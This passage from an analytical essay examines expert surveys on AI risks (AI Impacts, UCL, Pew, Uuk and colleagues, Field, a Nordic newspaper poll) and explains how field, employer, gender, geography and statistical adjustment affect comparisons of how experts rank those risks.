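This is a proper risk ranking, but only of the listed hazards, which did not include cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control over AI. A security specialist could therefore report concern about impersonation and data misuse but not about an attack on the power grid. In response to a separate question, 20 per cent said AI was "extremely" or "very" likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years.

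McClain and colleagues recorded respondents' gender, age, race, type of employer and years of work on AI, but not their discipline. They split the results by gender, age and employer. Among university employees, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of company employees. Fifty-four per cent of company employees and 45 per cent of university employees said AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned.

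The gap between men and women on that question was much wider, at 53 versus 30 per cent. Women were also far more worried than men about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. If women make up a larger share of ethics researchers than of machine learning researchers, ethicists would look more worried about bias even if discipline made no difference.

A survey's overall figure doesn't show what ethicists think, even if ethicists were invited. Large technical conferences publish many more papers than ethics conferences do, so computer scientists probably make up most of the sample. If 55 per cent of all respondents are very concerned about bias, ethicists and computer scientists may agree completely. But the total would also be 55 per cent if ethicists made up a tenth of respondents and 90 per cent of them were very concerned, compared with about 51 per cent of everyone else.

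Pew could presumably group its respondents by the conference it drew them from, to see whether people from the fairness conference worry more about bias than people from NeurIPS. This would have the same problem as Müller and Bostrom's groups, because many people who publish at fairness conferences are computer scientists who have chosen to work on fairness.

The United Nations also polled experts about AI risks in 2024. Its Secretary-General had set up an AI advisory body in October 2023, and the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, includes the responses in an annex, separately from those to a survey of AI's opportunities. The poll accompanied a wider consultation that, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)*, involved more than 2,000 people from all regions, 18 discussions on particular issues and over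 250 written submissions. Consulting that widely brings in many kinds of expertise, but it can reveal differences between fields only if the organisers record each respondent's discipline and publish the answers by discipline.

### Bias experts next to security experts

Uuk and colleagues came closest to surveying both ethicists and security specialists and distinguishing between them. They invited 303 experts, chosen for influential publications, leading roles in professional organisations or recommendations from colleagues. Of these, 76 completed the questionnaire. The researchers recorded each expert's area of expertise.

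| Area of expertise | Experts |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 29 |
| Discrimination and bias in AI | 14 |
| Democratic processes and AI | 13 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and AI | 12 |
| Critical infrastructure and AI | 8 |

These are topics rather than disciplines, so the philosophers could be in any of the five groups.

The experts considered 27 measures that AI developers might take, such as outside audits or whistleblower protection. They rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information drew the most agreement, from 70 to 91 per cent depending on the risk. Agreement on third-party audits before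 a model's release ranged from 62 to 87 per cent.

These results don't show how the experts rank the four risks. An expert may believe that audits would greatly reduce biased decisions and still consider bias the least serious of the four. Another may think a pathogen designed with AI would be by far the worst outcome, but give low ratings to the measures against it because they doubt that any of the 27 would prevent it.

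Uuk and colleagues pooled the ratings of all 76 experts, so the AI safety group, with more than a third of the sample, had the most influence on the results. Only one chart breaks the results down by area of expertise. It shows how many experts in each group put each measure among their ten favourites, and the researchers warn that the groups differ in size.

Splitting the ratings by field would reveal only very large differences. Grouping the experts on infrastructure with those on chemical to nuclear risks gives 20 security specialists, compared with 14 bias experts. With groups this small, the true gap would have to be about one standard deviation for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it.

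Without a direct survey, the evidence is mostly collections of individual opinions. In late 2026 WIRED asked several specialists about AI's dangers, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarised their answers in *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned against using AI models in nuclear operations. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, cited dangerous pathogens, and Natalie Foster, co-founder of the Economic Security Project, cited the effects of automation on workers.

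The choice of experts could explain why they seem to fear what they work on, since an editor who wants an article to cover many dangers will call a biologist about pathogens and a labour campaigner about jobs. The two computer scientists in the article gave different answers. Sayash Kapoor expected AI to give cyberattackers a temporary advantage over defenders, while Yoshua Bengio warned about the concentration of power.

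### Three mathematicians in Gothenburg

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a poll of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries on the risk that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the most pessimistic answers, putting the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

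The three figures are extreme even among people who worry about AI. In December 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, asked AI researchers a similar question without a deadline, so the answers should if anything be higher. The results, published in September 2026, had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the survey team combined three versions of the question, 26 per cent of respondents gave a probability of 25 per cent or more.

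A reader could easily conclude that mathematicians are unusually worried about AI, perhaps because they understand it in a way others don't. The three highest answers came from the same department, which is probably not pure luck. If the poll included exactly three mathematicians from Chalmers, all 50 people gave a figure, and the figures had nothing to do with workplace, the chance of those three giving the highest answers would be one in 19,600. With only 30 figures, it would be about one in 4,000. These odds exaggerate the case somewhat, because the result would have been just as striking if the three had shared some other trait, such as a country or an employer.

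But what the three have in common is both a discipline and a department, and the poll can't separate the two. Colleagues talk to each other, read the same papers and sometimes persuade one another, so their answers are worth less than three independent ones. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of colleagues and ρ is the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With three colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.5. Svenska Dagbladet may also have invited these professors because they were already known for their views on AI, in which case their answers would be even weaker evidence of what other mathematicians think.

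Three people would be too few even if the newspaper had chosen them at random from all the world's mathematicians. If 37 per cent of mathematicians put the risk at 60 per cent or more, the chance that three chosen at random would all do so is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 per cent. So three high answers out of three would be just about compatible with nearly two-thirds of mathematicians giving lower ones.

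Refusals also make it harder to compare fields in a poll like this. People who decline to give an estimate because they think too little is known are left out of any average, although theirs is a considered view. If philosophers refused more often than computer scientists, for instance, the philosophers' average would include only those willing to put a number on an unprecedented event.

To test whether mathematics helps explain the Chalmers answers, pollsters would need to ask the same question of mathematicians at other universities and researchers in other Chalmers departments. High estimates from mathematicians elsewhere would suggest that the discipline matters, whereas the university would be a likelier explanation if Chalmers engineers also gave high estimates. Müller and Bostrom's data are of little help because they had only ten respondents in mathematics and physics combined.

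## Differences among AI researchers by subfield, employer and safety work

Far more AI researchers than philosophers or mathematicians have answered surveys about AI risk, so differences within AI research should be easier to measure than differences between disciplines. But the published results of the two largest surveys don't break down risk answers by subfield, so they don't show whether people who work on vision, robotics or theory rank hazards differently from people who work on language. They do show how answers vary with employer, gender and views about advanced AI. A much smaller survey compares safety researchers with other AI researchers.

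### Concerns and extinction estimates in the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues sent the AI Impacts survey to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people replied. To keep the questionnaire short, they put most questions to only a random subset of the sample. One group of 1,345 rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. The paper gives exact percentages for six of the scenarios.

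| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

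Two other scenarios involved losing control of AI systems with badly set goals. In one, a powerful system causes a catastrophe, and in the other, the systems become powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions. They ranked seventh and tenth by share of "extreme" ratings. Even so, for each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

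Each respondent also answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

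The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on which average is used, the same answers from AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or 16 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of extinction is also consistent with the low rank of the loss-of-control scenarios, because a researcher who gives that probability may think the spread of false information almost certain and so rate it as the greater concern.

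Employer made almost no difference to these estimates, with a median of 5 per cent among both university and industry researchers. In a separate question, all respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for an "extremely good" outcome was 12.75 per cent among industry researchers and 10 per cent among academics, but both groups gave a median of 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" one.

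### How much respondents had thought about the subject

The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and offered five possible answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, "a lot" that the respondent had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" that it was a particular interest. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent among people who chose one of the two lowest answers and 9 per cent among those who chose one of the two highest. This four-point difference is small next to a standard deviation of 23 points.

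The figures in one appendix table of Grace and colleagues, which seem to show a much larger gap, can't be right. The table reports that 71 per cent of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little about it. But another table in the same appendix gives the first group a median of 5 per cent for that outcome, which is impossible if 71 per cent of its members answered above 10. The figures also conflict with the result for the whole sample, in which only 38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent. The two groups contain 1,734 of about 2,700 respondents, so to reach 38 per cent overall, almost nobody who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought could have answered 10 per cent or more. Some of the table's labels are probably in the wrong place, so the medians are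 more reliable.

People who had thought more gave a median probability of 15 per cent to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 per cent among those who had thought less. Both groups gave a median of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome.

### What the survey implies about subfields

The team asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to study the pace of progress in each area and did not publish risk estimates by area. Conferences are a rough substitute for areas. In 2022 the team invited authors from only two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four venues, including two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics. The average answer to the broad extinction question was 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

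About 58 per cent of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two conferences. If these people still averaged 15.7 per cent, as in 2022, the others must have averaged about 17, which suggests that a wider mix of specialties made little difference. But the 2022 figure rests on only 149 answers, and given its margin of error, the others' average could be anywhere from about 12 to 22 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nobody's views changed in the year after ChatGPT's release.

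Language researchers are the only subfield with their own survey among those Grace and colleagues review. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent agreed. This figure can't be compared with the 38 per cent of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, because the questions are too different. "Plausible" might mean a chance of one in a thousand to one person and one in three to another, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war need not end humanity.

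Survey results can differ by several percentage points even when the question is the same and the respondents are similar. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors and found a median estimate of 2 per cent for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, while AI Impacts found 5 per cent among authors at these conferences in both 2016 and 2022. A three-point gap between separate surveys of language and vision researchers would therefore not show that the subfields differ.

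A comparison within one survey would be much more reliable. If the 1,321 people who answered the broad extinction question were split equally among ten areas, each area would have about 130 people, enough to reliably detect a gap of about eight percentage points between two areas. Grace and colleagues have put their anonymised data online, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison.

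### The leading worries in the University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London recruited respondents from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires.

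The team could have compared subfields such as vision and language, which have their own categories, but it published no results by category. The categories would not have matched subfields exactly, because authors often list a paper under several. The sample also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI to their own problems, and social scientists who study it. The team did not use the website's separate robotics category, so the sample includes roboticists only if they also posted in one of the four categories it did use.

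The main question for ranking risks was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The table shows the most common answers and two less common categories about advanced AI.

| Worry | Share of 3,718 answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
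| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure, which they round to 3 per cent, and call it a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. Few respondents did put extinction first, but the figure depends on how the team divided related worries into categories. One researcher's first attempt, on a tenth of the answers, had 65 categories. The final list of 51 has separate ones for existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI", unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12 per cent of the answers, though the true total may be somewhat lower because an answer could count in up to three categories.

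Not all of that 12 per cent belongs under existential risk, since the sample answer for "advanced AI" only names artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the most interesting worry. But AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment together, so a fair comparison between the surveys would have to add at least disempowerment (1 per cent) and probably some of the answers on control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and points out that more respondents worried about control than about existential risk.

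The UCL team criticises the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for asking for probabilities in a way that hides uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that experts' guesses are rough but still useful, because policymakers have to act on some view of the future anyway. It also considers its own sample more reliable, partly because a larger share of the people it invited took part.

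The two surveys contradict each other less than this dispute suggests. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction may well name fraud as their single main worry if they expect criminals to use AI for it within the year. Neither survey shows how many people would answer this way, because UCL didn't ask for probabilities and AI Impacts didn't ask for a main worry.

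The surveys' results are mostly similar where they overlap. The UCL respondents also picked harms from a fixed list, most often choosing disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. False information therefore came first among the listed harms in both surveys.

### Gender, employer and belief in AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of several groups. The table gives the differences they report.

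| Worry | Share in one group | Share in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 8% of women | 4% of men |
| Hype | 7% of researchers in firms | 4% of researchers in universities |
| Jobs | 9% of researchers in firms | 7% of researchers in universities |
| Environment | 0% of researchers in firms | 2% of researchers in universities |
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% of those who think AGI is inevitable | 1% of those who don't |
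| Hype | 2% of those who think AGI is inevitable | 10% of those who don't |
| Privacy | 5% of those who think AGI is inevitable | 2% of those who don't |

The team tested these differences one at a time at the 5 per cent level. If they tested all 51 categories for each of the five traits they studied, they ran 255 tests, and about 13 would come out significant by chance. The differences in hype and environment between firms and universities, and in privacy between believers and non-believers in AGI, are far too strong to be explained this way, with p-values of about 0.00002 each. The paper gives no p-value for the two-point difference in jobs, which could easily be noise.

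Researchers' concern about the most publicized risks varies little by employer. Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk, which fits the identical medians in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but researchers in all sectors were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand those risks.

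The differences by belief in AGI are larger. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51 per cent of respondents agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The survey did not define AGI, so people may have agreed with quite different claims. The figures of 5 and 1 per cent for existential risk and alignment are probably for each category separately, because the two together make up as much as 7.4 per cent of all answers.

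Dividing these gaps by the standard deviation makes them comparable with gaps in other surveys. If a share *p* of people give a yes-or-no answer, its standard deviation is √(*p* × (1 − *p*)). About 5 per cent of respondents named hype, so the standard deviation is 0.22, and the eight-point gap between believers and non-believers in AGI is 0.36 standard deviations. All the other gaps in the table are about 0.2 standard deviations or smaller.

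People who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So the belief is associated with more worry about existential risk in some people and more enthusiasm in others. Yet about 95 per cent of those who hold it named something other than existential risk as their main worry.

### Safety researchers compared with academics and industry staff

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and published how strongly safety researchers, academics and industry staff agreed, on average, with each of nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns below give standardised gaps calculated from these averages, as absolute values.

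| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap, safety and academics | Gap, academics and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
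| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

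The first row is the most relevant to risk. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standardised gap between safety researchers and academics is

(3.27 − 1.57) ÷ 1.19 = 1.43

If answers in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen academic would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen safety researcher about 84% of the time. Gaps between expert groups in the LEAP panel were typically around 0.1.

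The number of safety researchers matters a great deal here, but Field does not state how many answered these questions. There were probably seven, since all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven, rounded to two decimals (1.57 is 11/7, and 4.71 is 33/7). By the same reasoning, the other averages fit 55 academics and 14 industry staff. These sizes are inferred, but all 27 averages are unlikely to fit them by chance.

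For gaps this large, the standard error needs an extra term:

√(1/7 + 1/55 + 1.43² ÷ (2 × 62)) = 0.42

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 2.3, so the true gap could be moderate or very large. If an eighth safety researcher had responded and strongly agreed that the risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen to 2.0 and the gap would have shrunk to 1.1.

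The margin is probably wider still because most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. People who know each other provide less evidence than strangers, as with the three mathematicians at Chalmers. If the seven safety researchers' answers had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as only 2.5 independent people, and the margin would run from about 0.1 to 2.7. The survey therefore gives fairly good grounds for thinking that safety researchers are more worried, but little evidence of how much more.

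The gap between academics and industry staff on the same statement is 0.25, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to 0.8, so there could be no difference or one large enough to matter. None of the nine gaps between these two groups reaches the 0.6 needed for statistical significance. There was also little difference between universities and industry in the much larger UCL and AI Impacts samples, so the true gap is probably small.

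### Does knowledge lead to concern, or concern to knowledge?

Field argues that the divide exists because many AI experts don't know the safety literature. The survey asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from it. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

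People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with its premises.

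A correlation of −0.23 is weak, with familiarity accounting for about 5 per cent of the variance in answers. Much of it may also come from the seven safety researchers, who know these terms because of their job. If these seven, about 8 per cent of the sample, were 1.4 standard deviations more familiar with the idea than everyone else and 1.4 less inclined to call the risks overstated, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.14 (0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 1.4, with a minus sign). The data would then show little connection between knowledge and concern among the other AI researchers.

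Concern could also lead people to learn about safety. Anyone who fears that AI will escape human control has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, apply for a safety fellowship and remember the terms. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem about their own finding. They write that thinking more about a topic should improve people's predictions, but that people may also think about it a lot because it already worries them.

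A survey of an audience at Harvard suggests how strong this sorting can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the speakers began, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, against 5 per cent among AI researchers, and the mean was 50.5 per cent against 16.2. The study attributes the difference partly to who attended, but also mentions a slightly different question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The figures show that worried people attended, but not what first made them worry, since many may have read about AI risk long before.

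Field ran a small experiment, which is the best way to separate the two explanations. Participants rated the statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

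This result is weak evidence against Field's explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a few pages may not have the same effect as months of study.

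In the AI Impacts survey, one group of respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Afterwards, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Unfamiliarity with the argument can't be the whole reason, since they had just read it.

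A better test would follow people over time. A safety fellowship could ask all its applicants about catastrophic risk before choosing among them, then ask all of them again a year later. If applicants were already as worried as Field's safety researchers, their concern must have come before the training. If worry grew mainly among those accepted, that would support Field's view, though colleagues' opinions could have influenced them as much as the literature did.

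## What remains after accounting for seniority and geography

Following people for a year is slow and expensive, so researchers who want to isolate the influence of field usually take a single survey and compare respondents who are alike in other ways. If the economists in a survey are older than the computer scientists, or more of them live in the United States, the two groups may disagree because of age or country rather than field. The adjusted field effect is the part of the raw gap between fields that remains among respondents alike in seniority, geography and other recorded traits. Researchers can't adjust for traits they didn't ask about or look up.

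### The regression equation

The usual tool is linear regression, which fits one equation to all the answers at once:

answer = constant + b₁ × field + b₂ × seniority + b₃ × region + b₄ × gender + b₅ × employer + error

In a hypothetical survey, economists and computer scientists rate the severity of job losses from AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The data include each respondent's rating and traits such as field, seniority and location.

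| Term | Value for each respondent | Meaning of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same for everyone | Expected answer of someone with a zero on every trait |
| Field | 1 for economists, 0 for computer scientists | The adjusted field effect |
| Seniority | Years since first degree | Change in the answer per extra year |
| Region | 1 for Asia, 0 for North America | Gap between people in the two regions who are otherwise alike |
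| Gender | 1 for women, 0 for men | Gap between women and men who are otherwise alike |
| Employer | 1 for companies, 0 for universities | Gap between company and university staff who are otherwise alike |
| Error | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | None |

The constant is the expected rating of a male computer scientist who has just graduated and works at a North American university. The fitted coefficients are those that minimize the sum of squared errors. With more than two fields, researchers pick one as the reference and give each of the others its own term, so each field's coefficient is the gap between it and the reference.

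Yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone names misuse as their main worry, enter the equation as 1 or 0, and the coefficients are differences in percentage points.

### A gap that disappears and a gap that grows

Suppose that 40 per cent of experts in region X and 20 per cent in region Y name misuse as their main worry, whatever their field. Most members of field A are in X, and most members of field B are in Y.

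| | Members in region X | Naming misuse in X | Naming misuse in Y | Naming misuse overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 80% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Field B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

The overall figure is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36 per cent for field A and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24 per cent for field B. The raw gap is 12 percentage points, but the two fields have the same figure within each region. A regression on these answers would give a constant of 20 and coefficients of 20 for region X and zero for field.

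The same arithmetic works for any trait:

raw gap = adjusted field effect + effect of the trait × difference in the trait between the fields

Here the result is 0 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12. If the fields differ in several traits, each trait adds its own product, which may be negative.

Adjusting for seniority can widen the gap between two fields when the field with higher ratings is more senior and ratings fall with seniority. Suppose that economists rate job losses 0.4 points higher than computer scientists of the same seniority, and that ratings in both fields fall by 0.02 points with each year since the first degree. If the average economist in the survey graduated 25 years ago and the average computer scientist 10 years ago, the raw gap is 0.4 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standardised gap is 0.08 before adjustment and 0.33 after it. The typical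 gaps in LEAP's first three waves were about as small as 0.08, but they were unadjusted, so some could be larger after adjustment.

Adjustment also costs precision. The regression can only separate field from region by comparing people of different fields in the same region, and there are few such people if the fields live in different places. In the example with regions X and Y the correlation between field and region is 0.6, which raises the standard error of the field coefficient by a factor of

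1 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25

With 60 people in each field, the smallest standardised gap that a survey would detect 80 per cent of the time rises from 0.51 to 0.64. If 95 per cent of field A and only 5 per cent of field B lived in X, the correlation between field and living in X would be 0.9 and the detectable gap would be about 1.2. If the two fields had no regions in common, no regression could separate the effect of field from the effect of region.

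The equation also treats the gap between the fields as the same in every region. If economists worry more than computer scientists in Europe and less in Asia, the field coefficient averages the two gaps and may be near zero. Researchers can check this by adding a term for economists in Asia, but they need far more respondents to estimate it well.

### Geography, gender and seniority among machine learning researchers

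A survey from autumn 2019 shows how much answers can vary with geography among people in the same profession. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Each researcher rated five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13, on how important it was to manage them carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

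Most of the problems averaged about 2.5, and bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles and failures of critical AI systems were among the highest. Risks from competition between the United States and China had the lowest average, 1.77. On this item, researchers with a first degree from China averaged 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with a first degree from the United States and 1.59 for those with one from Europe. These averages are rough because only about 200 people rated each problem, and the gap between the groups with Chinese and American degrees was not statistically significant.

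The difference between 1.59 and 2.26 is large enough to distort a comparison of fields. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents in one field and 20 per cent in another took their first degree in China, and everyone else took theirs in Europe. The raw gap between the fields on this item would be 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.27 points, even if discipline made no difference. Hiring bias and technological unemployment scored only about 0.3 points below most of the other problems, so a shift of that size could move a problem several places in a ranking.

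Geography can also be measured in more than one way, such as by region of work or region of first degree. Asia accounted for 39 per cent of respondents' first degrees but only 12 per cent of their workplaces, while North America accounted for 27 per cent of first degrees and 54 per cent of workplaces. A regression that controls for region of work would treat a researcher who grew up in Shanghai and one who grew up in Chicago as alike if both now work in California. For the risks of US–China competition, the place of the first degree is probably the better control.

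Gender matters too, but it doesn't always affect rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that men tended to give lower importance scores than other respondents across the whole list. If everyone in a group scores every hazard 0.2 points lower, the order of the hazards stays the same. In the Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts, the gap between women and men depended on the hazard. Forty-five per cent of women and 35 per cent of men were highly worried about AI weakening human connection, while the two were similarly worried about job losses. The share of experts highly worried about human connection would therefore be about three percentage points higher in a field where half the experts are women than in one where a fifth are, with little difference on job losses, and this could change the field's ranking.

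*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also fitted a regression to the 2019 survey data, with terms for seniority, geography, gender and employer together. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until 289 of the researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming the typical paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. This is a forecast of capability rather than a risk ranking, and it dates from three years before ChatGPT, but the regression shows what such controls can and can't detect.

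| Term in the full model | Coefficient | Standard error | Effect on the forecast number of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question gave probabilities and asked for years, instead of the reverse | −0.570 | 0.195 | 43% fewer |
| First degree from Asia, compared with North America | −0.495 | 0.230 | 39% fewer |
| First degree from Europe, compared with North America | −0.160 | 0.264 | 15% fewer |
| Women and others, compared with men | −0.373 | 0.290 | 31% fewer |
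| Works in academia | 0.176 | 0.177 | 19% more |

The percentages in the last column come from converting the logarithms back to years. The paper's text gives 49 and 57 per cent for the effects of an Asian degree and of the question's wording. Those figures are the coefficients read directly as percentages, an approximation that works only for small coefficients.

The two measures of seniority, years since first degree and number of citations, made no detectable difference. An Asian degree appeared to reduce the number of years by about 4 to 61 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the regression to mention that none of its results would remain significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that run many tests. The full model has 16 coefficients besides the constant, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05 ÷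 16, or about 0.003, but the smallest, for the question's wording, is about 0.004.

The model has no term for field, because everyone in the sample had published at a machine learning conference, and no term for subfield. It therefore can't show whether a robotics researcher and a theorist with similar careers would give different dates.

### Controls that hide part of the effect

A comparison between fields is fairer when it controls for traits that people have before they choose a field, such as gender or the country where they grew up. It can be a mistake to also control for traits that the field may have shaped.

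Belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near is the clearest example of a factor that could explain the remaining differences between fields. In the University College London survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Suppose that 60 per cent of philosophers and 20 per cent of computer scientists think AGI is near, and that in both fields 30 per cent of those who think so name loss of control as their main worry, compared with 5 per cent of those who don't. Then 20 per cent of philosophers (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5) and 10 per cent of computer scientists (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5) name loss of control.

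The raw gap is ten percentage points, and a regression with a term for belief in AGI would put the field effect at zero. Whether zero is right depends on where the belief came from, and the survey answers would be the same either way. If people come to expect AGI because of what they read and discuss as philosophers, their field changed their ranking through that belief, and controlling for it removes the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Zero is right if they already expected AGI and took up philosophy to think about it.

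Statisticians call a trait that carries part of an effect in this way a mediator. They split the total effect of field into a direct effect, which remains when the mediator is held fixed, and an indirect effect, which runs through the mediator. In the example, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is (0.6 − 0.2) × (30 − 5), or ten points. A ministry choosing members for an advisory panel needs the total effect, because the philosophers it invites will bring their beliefs with them. Someone who wants to know why philosophers worry more needs the direct and indirect effects separately.

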